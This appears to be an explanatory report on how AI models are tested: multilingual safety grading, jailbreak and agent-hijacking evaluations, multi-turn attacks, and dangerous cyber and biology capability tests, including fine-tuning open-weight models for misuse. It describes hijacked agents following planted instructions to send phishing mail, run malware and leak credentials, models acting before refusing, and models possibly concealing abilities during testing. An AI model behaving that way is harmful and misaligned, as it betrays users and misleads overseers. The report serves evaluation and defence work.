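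Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that public document tests differ in what they would catch. The data company Surge AI created GDP.pdf, a test with 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. Artificial Analysis runs each task five times and grades the answers against 1,275 criteria. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 95% of the time would pass about half its attempts.

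The grader for GDP.pdf receives the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document. It can check whether the answer contains the right figure, but it can't detect an invented sentence on a point that no criterion covers, so a model could add false claims to its answers and still score well.

MLCR-AA, a set of 60 questions about long medical records, comes closer to testing faithfulness. At least two of three graders must find the answer complete and free of claims that contradict the record. On that wording, an answer with an invented symptom could pass if the record neither confirms nor denies it. Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 private legal tasks, is the strictest of the three tests. Its graders check the work against the source documents, and a single material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero. A buyer who wants a model for summaries should look for this kind of check,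 because a high score on GDP.pdf could come mainly from finding the right passages.

### Translated tests and locally written ones

The main Artificial Analysis ranking consists of tests in English. For other languages, the company runs Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual version of a well-known set of exam questions. It has about 400 questions in each of 16 languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Yoruba and Burmese.

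With 400 questions and a score of 70%, the standard error is 2.3 points, so small gaps between languages may be due to chance. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. After correcting for this, a model that scores 85% in English and 40% in Yoruba can answer about 80% of the English questions and 20% of the Yoruba ones without guessing. That is a fourfold difference, though the raw scores differ only about twofold. Because the model only has to pick a letter, a good score does not show that it can write a readable sentence in Yoruba.

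Translating a test can change more than its language, so a difference in scores may have other causes. When Canada's AI safety institute tested models in Cantonese, its translators wrote for readers in Hong Kong, but its graders judged the responses by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was meant to test whether a model would help to violate copyright. It could not test this under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

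Translating a test by machine adds errors. The Canadian team found that software translating into Cantonese often produced Mandarin vocabulary and simplified characters, and a native speaker had to correct the output heavily. A low score on an uncorrected test may therefore underestimate how well a model understands Cantonese.

Local authors avoid these problems by writing questions about their own laws, schools and institutions. But their test will differ from the English one in difficulty as well as language, so its scores cannot measure how much worse a model is in Cantonese than in English. A company with customers in Hong Kong should start with locally written questions, because it probably cares more about whether the model can answer its customers' questions than about how the model's Cantonese compares with its English. A researcher who wants to compare languages needs careful translations.

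### Tokenizers and answers in the wrong language

The tokenizer can put some languages at a disadvantage before the model has computed anything. Developers build its vocabulary from common sequences of characters in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, frequent English words become single tokens, while words in Telugu (a major language of southern India) break into small fragments. If the vocabulary has no suitable fragment, the tokenizer may fall back on individual bytes, and the standard encoding uses three bytes for each Telugu character. In the worst case, 1,000 characters of Telugu become 3,000 tokens, compared with about 250 for 1,000 characters of English.

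Real tokenizers usually do better than this, but if Telugu still needs more tokens than English, the same document costs more to process in Telugu and fills more of the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. A limit on the length of the answer also cuts off Telugu sooner. Artificial Analysis sets a limit of 16,384 output tokens for most models that do not reason before answering. That would hold about 65,000 characters of English but only about 5,500 of Telugu in the worst case. During pretraining, a fixed number of tokens also covers fewer sentences in Telugu than in English.

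Splitting words into fragments can make some tasks harder in any language. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". They suggest this was partly because the model receives the word in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out before answering, counted correctly.

A model sometimes understands a question but replies in another language. In one Telugu test, a model wrote an incoherent paragraph in Telugu about a man in Yokohama, then switched to English and described the life of the actress Reese Witherspoon two times. The prompt had mentioned neither English nor Witherspoon. A model may also answer a Telugu question correctly in English, which would pass a test of knowledge but wouldn't help a customer who reads only Telugu. Testers should therefore record the language of a response separately from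 its correctness.

### The joint safety exercise

The Cantonese and Telugu examples come from an exercise that Singapore's AI safety institute led with counterparts in eight other jurisdictions. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models in ten languages. They name the models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), but say both have 20 to 30 billion parameters. Mistral Large is far larger than that, so it is unclear which Mistral model they ran.

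The full set had 699 prompts: 251 designed to get the model to ignore its instructions (jailbreaking), 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated the prompts from English and had native speakers check the translations, though some languages had only part of the set. One model graded every response, and then people graded the responses too. Where the grades differed, the published rates use the human grade.

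On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but all languages were within about 10–15% of it. Results were weakest for jailbreaking, where at least one model scored around 50% in each of Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili (Swahili). In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points.

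On privacy, by contrast, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below it for the other. With 148 prompts, the standard error is around 3 points, and comparing English with the best of several languages will produce some gap by chance. Chance may explain all of the 8% gap, but it is a less likely explanation for the 14% gap. The exercise used a single run per language.

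The results for the model grader are probably the most useful part for other testers. Its grades differed from people's on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. The rate was between 6% and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages, including English. In Japanese, this rate was larger than the difference between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so a tester who relied on the grader alone could have reported a false gap or missed a real one.

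The errors also tended to make the models look safer than they were. In the most common error, a model began with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the grader marked the response acceptable. In one case, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended legal advice. The grader accepted this because of the warning, but the human annotator thought the detail encouraged the test.

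Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, since most languages had few annotators and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. But Vij and colleagues examined cases where the English and non-English verdicts differed and found that more than 80% came from real differences in what the model had written.

A model can also seem safe because it writes a language poorly. For example, a jumbled answer about forging documents gives no usable help. The institutes added a "not applicable" label partly for such cases, and anyone repeating the exercise should report how often graders used it. Otherwise, a later model that writes better Telugu might seem less safe when it is only easier to understand.

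Later work has moved towards more serious harms. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyberattacks. It notes that the same output can be low-risk in one country and dangerous in another, because laws, infrastructure and attackers' behaviour differ. If so, even a perfect translation of an English safety test would miss some local dangers.

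Factual accuracy also varies by language. A buyer who tested Mistral's Medium only in French would have missed the denials about Xinjiang that Mendès France collected in Chinese.

### Training histories that fit the same result

A tester who finds a false answer or a weak score often wants to know what in the training produced it. Take the wrong birthdays from DeepSeek-V3. At least four histories could lead to such an answer:

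- The training text never gave Kalai's birthday.
- The text gave it once or twice, and the model did not retain it.
- The text contained a false date, which the model learned.
- The developer fine-tuned the model on answers from another model, which had guessed.

None of these four explanations accounts for why the model answered at all, when Kalai and colleagues had told it to answer only if it knew. The fine-tuning data may have included few examples of declining to answer, or the reward signal may have favoured confident answers. Either could combine with any of the four explanations.

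Repeating the question narrows the possible explanations a little. If the training text had repeated one false date many times, the model would probably have given that date each time. It gave three different dates, which makes that explanation less likely but fits the others about equally well.

Now suppose a model scores 40% in Telugu and 80% in English on a careful translation with human graders, so that neither the test nor the grading explains the gap. The developer may have:

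- included very little Telugu in the pretraining text;
- included plenty of Telugu, but mostly poor machine translations;
- used a tokenizer that breaks Telugu into tiny fragments;
- pretrained the model well in Telugu, then fine-tuned it only on English and Chinese examples.

Someone who fine-tuned the model after its release may also have weakened its Telugu without noticing.

The tokenizer is the easiest of these explanations to check, because it is included in the model download. A buyer can run the same paragraph through it in both languages and count the tokens. But even if Telugu needs six times as many, the other explanations remain possible, because a developer who paid little attention to Telugu when building the tokenizer may well have collected little Telugu text too.

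## Testing resistance to attack

Accuracy tests use ordinary questions, but an attacker picks inputs that are likely to make the model fail and keeps changing them until one works. The failure rate under attack therefore depends partly on the attacker's skill and patience. Testers also cannot take a random sample of future attacks, because those attacks have not been invented yet.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and hijacked agents

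Testers measure three separate properties, and different people get hurt when each one fails.

The simplest test is whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as writing messages for a bank fraud. If it complies, the fraud's victims are harmed, and they may never have used the model. A model can also refuse harmless requests, which harms ordinary users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that counts both kinds of error, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest.

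A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model answer a request that it would normally refuse. The victims are again third parties, though the company whose chatbot gave the answer may have to account for it.

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by reading email, editing files or sending messages. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The user may lose files or passwords despite having asked for nothing wrong. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the problem to the way agents generally receive trusted instructions and untrusted material in a single input, with no clear separation between the two.

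A model can do well on one of these properties and badly on the others. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Moonshot's open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% under one jailbreak. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a hijacking test, attacks on the same model succeeded in 50.0% of cases, the fourth-highest rate among 22 models.

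### Refusals by models that can act

On 3 December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks models, published a test of 15 open-weight models working as agents. It took 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to each model five times, in a sandbox with no internet connection. Other models graded the results. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4%, and M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, in 44.2%.

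Repeating a request helped the attacker. M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3% of requests at least once in five runs, and for an attacker who can try again, this figure is more relevant than the average compliance rate of 44.2% per run. If every run had carried an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, the five-run figure would have been about 95%. Instead, the model refused nearly a third of the requests in all five runs and complied with the rest in about 65% of runs.

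The test also showed that what a model says can be a poor guide to what it did. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused in the end but had already taken an action. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. This difference may arise only because a model that is going to refuse usually does so in words, so making a model write first might not make it safer.

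### How to build a hijacking test

Each scenario in a hijacking test combines a user's legitimate task, such as summarising the morning's email, with an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send a login code to a stranger. The tester fills a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, plants the attacker's text in one of them and gives the agent the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A program can often check the workspace directly, for example for whether the code was sent, which avoids some of the mistakes graders make when they judge text.

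Testers can use a fixed list of published attacks or develop new ones for the model. Published attacks take little effort to run and make models easy to compare, but developers can train their models to resist them. In tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported in January 2025, CAISI found that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. It then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's workspace.

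The team developed its attacks on some user tasks (the development set) and measured them on others. This prevents luck from inflating the success rate of the attack chosen as best. Suppose a tester instead tries 31 attacks on the same 20 scenarios and reports the best result. If each attack really works 10% of the time and the results are independent, there is about a 75% chance that at least one attack will succeed in five or more scenarios. The tester would then report a success rate of 25% or higher, when the true rate is 10%.

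An average over several attacker goals can also mislead. CAISI tested five, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some goals were much easier to achieve than others. Running a malicious script was both easy and serious, so the average understates that risk. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. The higher figure is more realistic for an agent that reads email, because an attacker can send 25 emails almost for free.

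### DeepSeek in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of them, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated workspace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

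These differences are large, but the figure of 12 is a ratio, so the rates could be 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But all the Chinese models came from one company, and the four American ones came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

By contrast, CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, found that none of the attacks it measured hijacked the model. CAISI used four attacker goals and planted the attacker's instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. For each combination of goal and location, it picked whichever of 31 public attacks performed best on a development set, then measured that attack on new scenarios.

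CAISI also ran an automated system that tried successive attacks on each model and kept track of the best one so far. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This evidence is weaker because the test covered only one attacker goal and one place to plant the instructions, with five runs.

GLM-5.2 may have resisted the public attacks because Z.ai trained it on them or on similar ones, or because it is better at ignoring planted instructions in general. If it had only learned to recognise published attacks, new ones should have beaten it about as quickly as they beat the other open-weight models. They seem to have taken longer, so at least some of the resistance is probably general.

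It was also fairly resistant to jailbreaks. CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, and it complied with few of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. A test that counted only whether the model agreed to help would not have measured this.

PromptArmor's attacks, however, succeeded against GLM-5.2 in 39.0% of cases. It took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks modelled on ones its staff had found in real products. Zero and 39% can both be correct because the two tests used different attacks and tasks. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it benefits when attack success rates look high, and it advertises its test as having the highest success rates against leading models. Its figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often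 a company's agent will be hijacked.

### Judging a model by its country

PromptArmor's list includes 14 American and eight Chinese models. The average attack success rate is 29% for the American models and 41% for the Chinese ones, so a buyer who knew only a model's country would do better to choose an American one. But the American rates range from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5, while the Chinese rates all fall between 30.5% and 51.4%. The seven most resistant models and the two least resistant are all American.

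A model's country of origin is even less helpful to someone who needs open weights, because the five most resistant models are all closed ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Among American open-weight models, Inkling 2 Small had a rate of 30.0% and Reflection's Beam 1.0 had 72.9%, with GLM-5.2 between them.

Jailbreak tests also show wide variation within one country. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of four American closed models by how much it cost to break them. An attacker could break either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300, but the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the test.

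CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but not the other way round. A company testing an open-weight model should therefore include attacks that have worked on the best closed models.

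### Attacks spread over several turns

Many jailbreak tests send one prompt and judge one answer. A real attacker can reply to a refusal, or start with harmless questions and work towards the harmful one. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on eight open-weight models. The researchers work for Cisco, used its security product for the tests and state that the findings are meant to inform readers of the value of "professional AI security solutions".

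The table shows their attack success rates.

| Model | Developer's country | One prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | China | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | China | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | US | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | US | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | US | 15.3% | 25.9% |

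Each model received 1,024 single prompts. The paper reports 499 conversations across all models. If divided evenly, that would be about 62 per model, with a standard error of up to six percentage points. Most of the increases are far too large to be sampling error.

But the two columns differ in more than the number of turns. The single prompts came from Cisco's private database, while the conversations used a separate list of 96 harmful aims and an attacker that adapted to each answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that measured success changes substantially with the grader, because graders differ on what counts as partial or full success. *MultiBreak* (2026) made a closer comparison, using the same harmful aims for single prompts and conversations, and also found that conversations exposed more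 weaknesses. Cisco's finding that conversations expose more weaknesses is therefore credible, but the exact size of the difference it reports is not.

Chang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's low rate reflects Google's emphasis on safety. Gemma 3 1B is also by far the smallest model in the table, so it may sometimes have failed to follow a long conversation or given answers too poor to count as successful attacks. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

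Cisco's newer study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested 15 closed models. The success rates of attacks over several turns ranged from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, so closed models can have this weakness too. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.7% with one prompt to 24.7% over several turns. For the three Amazon models, however, it fell by 26 to 35 percentage points, so a model's multi-turn rate cannot be estimated by scaling up its single-prompt rate. The study's rates are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because it used different prompts and Conley and Chang chose many of them for their effectiveness.

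### Filters and settings

In CAISI's hijacking and jailbreak tests of GLM-5.2, the American closed models ran with the filters used in their public versions, while GLM-5.2 ran with no added filters, as it would if a company hosted it and did nothing more. Artificial Analysis makes the same choice for its safety index. This comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between a hosted product and a download with no added filters, but it doesn't show which model resists attacks better without added filters. Some of the American models' advantage may come from their filters, and a buyer of an open-weight model can add filters too.

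CAISI had versions of some American models with the outside filters switched off, but used them only to measure capabilities. Running the hijacking test on those versions would have shown how much the filters contributed to the models' resistance.

The 2025 evaluation could have run DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss on local weights, but not GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* therefore overgeneralised when it reported that the models ran on local weights, so that the results reflected "the base systems themselves".

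Settings can affect a model's resistance to attack as much as filters do. When Conley and Chang switched on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. A company that turns reasoning off to save money could lose much of the resistance shown in a published test.

Which results matter also depends on who hosts the model. Jailbreak resistance does little to stop criminals who want harmful answers, because they can download the weights and remove the refusals. It still matters to a company whose customers can reach the model only through its product. Resistance to hijacking matters to any company that lets an agent read outsiders' text, because an attacker who writes that text cannot alter the company's copy of the model.

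### What a company should test

A company should test the whole system it plans to run, with its own instructions, tools, filters and settings. Repeating the test without the filters will show how much of the system's resistance to attack depends on them, which is useful to know before someone changes or disables one.

Testers should base the attacker's goals on what the agent can do. Suppose a travel company's assistant reads messages from guests and can look up bookings and issue refunds. The serious failures are revealing another guest's address and paying out money, and testers should report the attack success rate for each. They should plant the attack text wherever an outsider can write, including reviews, attachments and property descriptions. If the assistant does not need to issue refunds, removing that permission is a more reliable safeguard than any test result.

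The tester should start with public attacks, because a model that fails those needs no further testing. After that, people or software should develop attacks against this system, using one set of tasks to improve the attacks and another to measure them. The tester should judge whether an attack succeeded from the record of what the agent did, since an agent can refuse after it has acted. Some runs should contain no attack, to check that the defences haven't stopped the agent from doing its job.

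If 300 attacks all fail, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the success rate, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same source. A determined attacker might still find one that works. Reporting the effort, such as "two people tried for a week and made 3,000 attempts", is more informative because the company can compare it with what an attacker might gain.

Finally, the company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model. On PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded in 31.4% of cases against Kimi K3 and 50.0% against the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

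## Testing for dangerous capabilities

A jailbreak does little harm if the model's answers would not help a criminal. Governments and developers therefore also test how much a model could help with serious attacks, mainly cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A single test result can reflect three properties. *Capability* is what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its best performance through good prompts, tools or further training, an effort they call elicitation. *Propensity* is what the model does when someone simply asks, or when a task leaves it a choice. *Safeguards* are the trained refusals and outside filters meant to stop it from helping with dangerous requests.

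A model that refuses every question about growing a dangerous virus has a low propensity to help, and its safeguards work against direct requests, but its refusals don't show whether it could have answered. Another model may answer every question incorrectly. Some tests, such as PropensityBench, measure only propensity. Meta ran PropensityBench on its Muse Spark model before release, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*.

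### What a failed attempt shows

If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, it has the capability to do so. A failed attempt doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, because it might have succeeded with better tools, a different prompt or more time.

A failure is still evidence, and how much depends on the quality of the attempt. Suppose the test would reveal the capability with probability d if the model had it. A model without the capability always fails, so the likelihood ratio is

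P(fail | no capability) / P(fail | capability) = 1 / (1 − d)

Let d be the probability that a test reveals a capability the model has. If d is 50%, a model without the capability is only twice as likely to fail the test as a model with it. If d is 90%, it is ten times as likely. A tester who began at even odds would still give the capability a 33% chance after the model failed the weaker test, and 9% after it failed the stronger one. Nobody knows d, because it depends on how the test's methods compare with methods that nobody has tried yet.

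RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* shows how much the method can matter. RAND, an American research institute, had asked people to attempt hacking challenges with help from AI. The help made no statistically significant difference, and people almost never solved the harder challenges. RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, software that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and a little human supervision. The models were also newer, so the improvement wasn't due to the software alone. Still, anyone who had used the first study to judge what AI could do would soon have badly underestimated it.

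### The model after others have changed it

The developer of a closed model can test roughly what its users will get, but other people will alter an open-weight model after its release. They can remove its trained refusals, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as much easier than with closed models. They can also train it further on hacking or biology, or connect it to better tools.

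Tests should therefore cover the most dangerous version of a model that someone could realistically make. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats ordinary output tests as a lower bound on the worst case. It recommends that developers fine-tune a model for misuse and test the result as a necessary step before release. Developers who filter the training data still need this step, because harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered biology model and be recoverable, as Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* explains.

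"Realistically" is hard to define. An attacker with unlimited money could train a dangerous model from scratch instead of downloading an open-weight one, so the tester has to assume a budget and level of skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorous estimates of worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

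The first prominent test of this kind was of OpenAI's gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played an attacker trying to make the model as dangerous as possible. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

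They made a version that refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities. They also trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, in which the solver must break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The hacking version could also browse the web, so the team blocked sites that contained solutions.

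The modifications made a large difference in biology. On a set of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the experts' score of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have measured its refusals rather than its knowledge. Scores across the biology tests improved partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable.

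The modified model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, OpenAI's closed model, by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The hacking version improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as misjudging time limits or giving up and guessing. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero on five simulated networks.

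OpenAI calls its threshold for concern "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the modified models had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

This is a negative result from a strong attempt. OpenAI used its own best training methods, and few attackers could have done better at the time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data, used simple tools, and did not try putting back the dangerous text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The weights have not changed since August 2025, but the software that people can connect to them has improved, and the result does not account for that.

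OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little marginal risk, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. The team had not fine-tuned those other models for misuse, so it probably underestimated them, which makes the argument somewhat stronger. But every developer can make the same argument. If each release scores three points higher than the last, each one adds little, yet after ten releases open-weight models score 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and say developers should consider absolute risk too.

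### Releases in 2026

More capable open-weight models followed in 2026. Meta's October announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), reports that the model received extra safety training because its weights would be public, and that it met Meta's thresholds for release. The announcement mentions no tests of modified versions, though Meta said a full evaluation report would come later.

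Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August until vetted security partners had evaluated the model for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay like this is useful because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

Testing by fine-tuning may become less reliable if models can recognise such training and conceal their abilities. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which simulated OpenAI's biology set-up, examines whether a model could do this.

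### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 measured both capability and safeguards. One test, ExploitBench, covers 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model receives an unpatched copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from reaching the vulnerable code to running arbitrary code on the target. The score is the percentage of available achievements earned, so a model can score well above zero without taking over a machine.

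The table gives percentage scores from CAISI, with standard errors. CTF Archive is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

GLM-5.2 was well behind the American models, though CAISI thought it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. The American models ran without their external filters. Those filters would have lowered the American models' scores and made the gap look smaller than it was.

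The safeguard results depended on how CAISI framed the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when CAISI presented ten ExploitBench tasks as ordinary technical work, even though those tasks involve building real attacks. A tester who used only the openly malicious requests would have concluded that GLM-5.2 usually refuses to help with hacking.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI tested the American models with their public filters on. It graded whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results are weak evidence of how much GLM-5.2 knows about dangerous biology.

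CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested prompts alone. An attacker who first removes the model's refusals will find misuse easier.

CAISI did not test any version with the refusals removed, which could also have lowered capability scores if a model refused part of a task it could do. Refusals probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, because the model refused none of the ten tasks CAISI checked.

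### Kimi K3 and the simulated company

Later that month, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights.

The main test used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The model started with access to the network and had to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the steps ran from reconnaissance through stolen passwords to data theft. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

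Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and averaged about 15 steps in the other nine. Reaching step 17 does not mean that a model has done about half the work, because later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

The single completion is the more important result for an open-weight model. It shows that Kimi K3 can finish the attack under these conditions, but not how often. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If the rate is 10%, all ten attempts would fail about 35% of the time, and the institutes would then have reported no completions for the same model. An attacker who can keep trying does not need a high success rate. At 10%, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance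 of at least one success.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real company's would be because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off security alerts, and a route that its designers had put there on purpose. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack a small company's network on its own if the network had vulnerabilities and poor defences, and if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion.

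The assessment was also preliminary. The institutes ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's report, and the joint assessment does not explain the change, so differences of two or three points between reports are best ignored.

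Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code, the most serious result on ExploitBench, in any of the 41 tasks. The leading models did so in 20 on average. By the 3/n rule, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the real uncertainty is greater because all the tasks involve the same piece of software. The institutes did not report fine-tuning Kimi K3 or removing its refusals. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably had little effect on its results, but further training might have improved them.

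Earlier results on the same network suggest how quickly open-weight models catch up. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, averaged 16 steps. Kimi K3 reached about the same level five months later. In UK AISI's tests on 70 shorter hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 about four months after Opus 4.6's release, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But GLM-5.2 averaged only 11 steps on the simulated network, so its lag was longer for attacks that require sustained planning.

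### How added software changes a ranking

In September 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen published the Cyber Weapon Index, a ranking of 18 models. Each model's ranking is based on the average of two scores out of 100. One measures how well the model finds vulnerabilities in software without seeing the source code, and the other measures how far it gets in an intrusion into a defended corporate network. Each model issued commands one at a time, with no supporting software. Booz Allen scored the intrusions from the network's logs, which is better than relying on a model's own reports.

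Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranked Claude Mythos first, with a score of 80. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with an overall score of 13, based on 27 for intrusion and 0 for finding vulnerabilities. Booz Allen then connected Claude Sonnet (presumably the same version) to an attack harness, software that gives a model tools and memory, feeds back the results of its actions and keeps it working towards a goal. With the harness, Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos.

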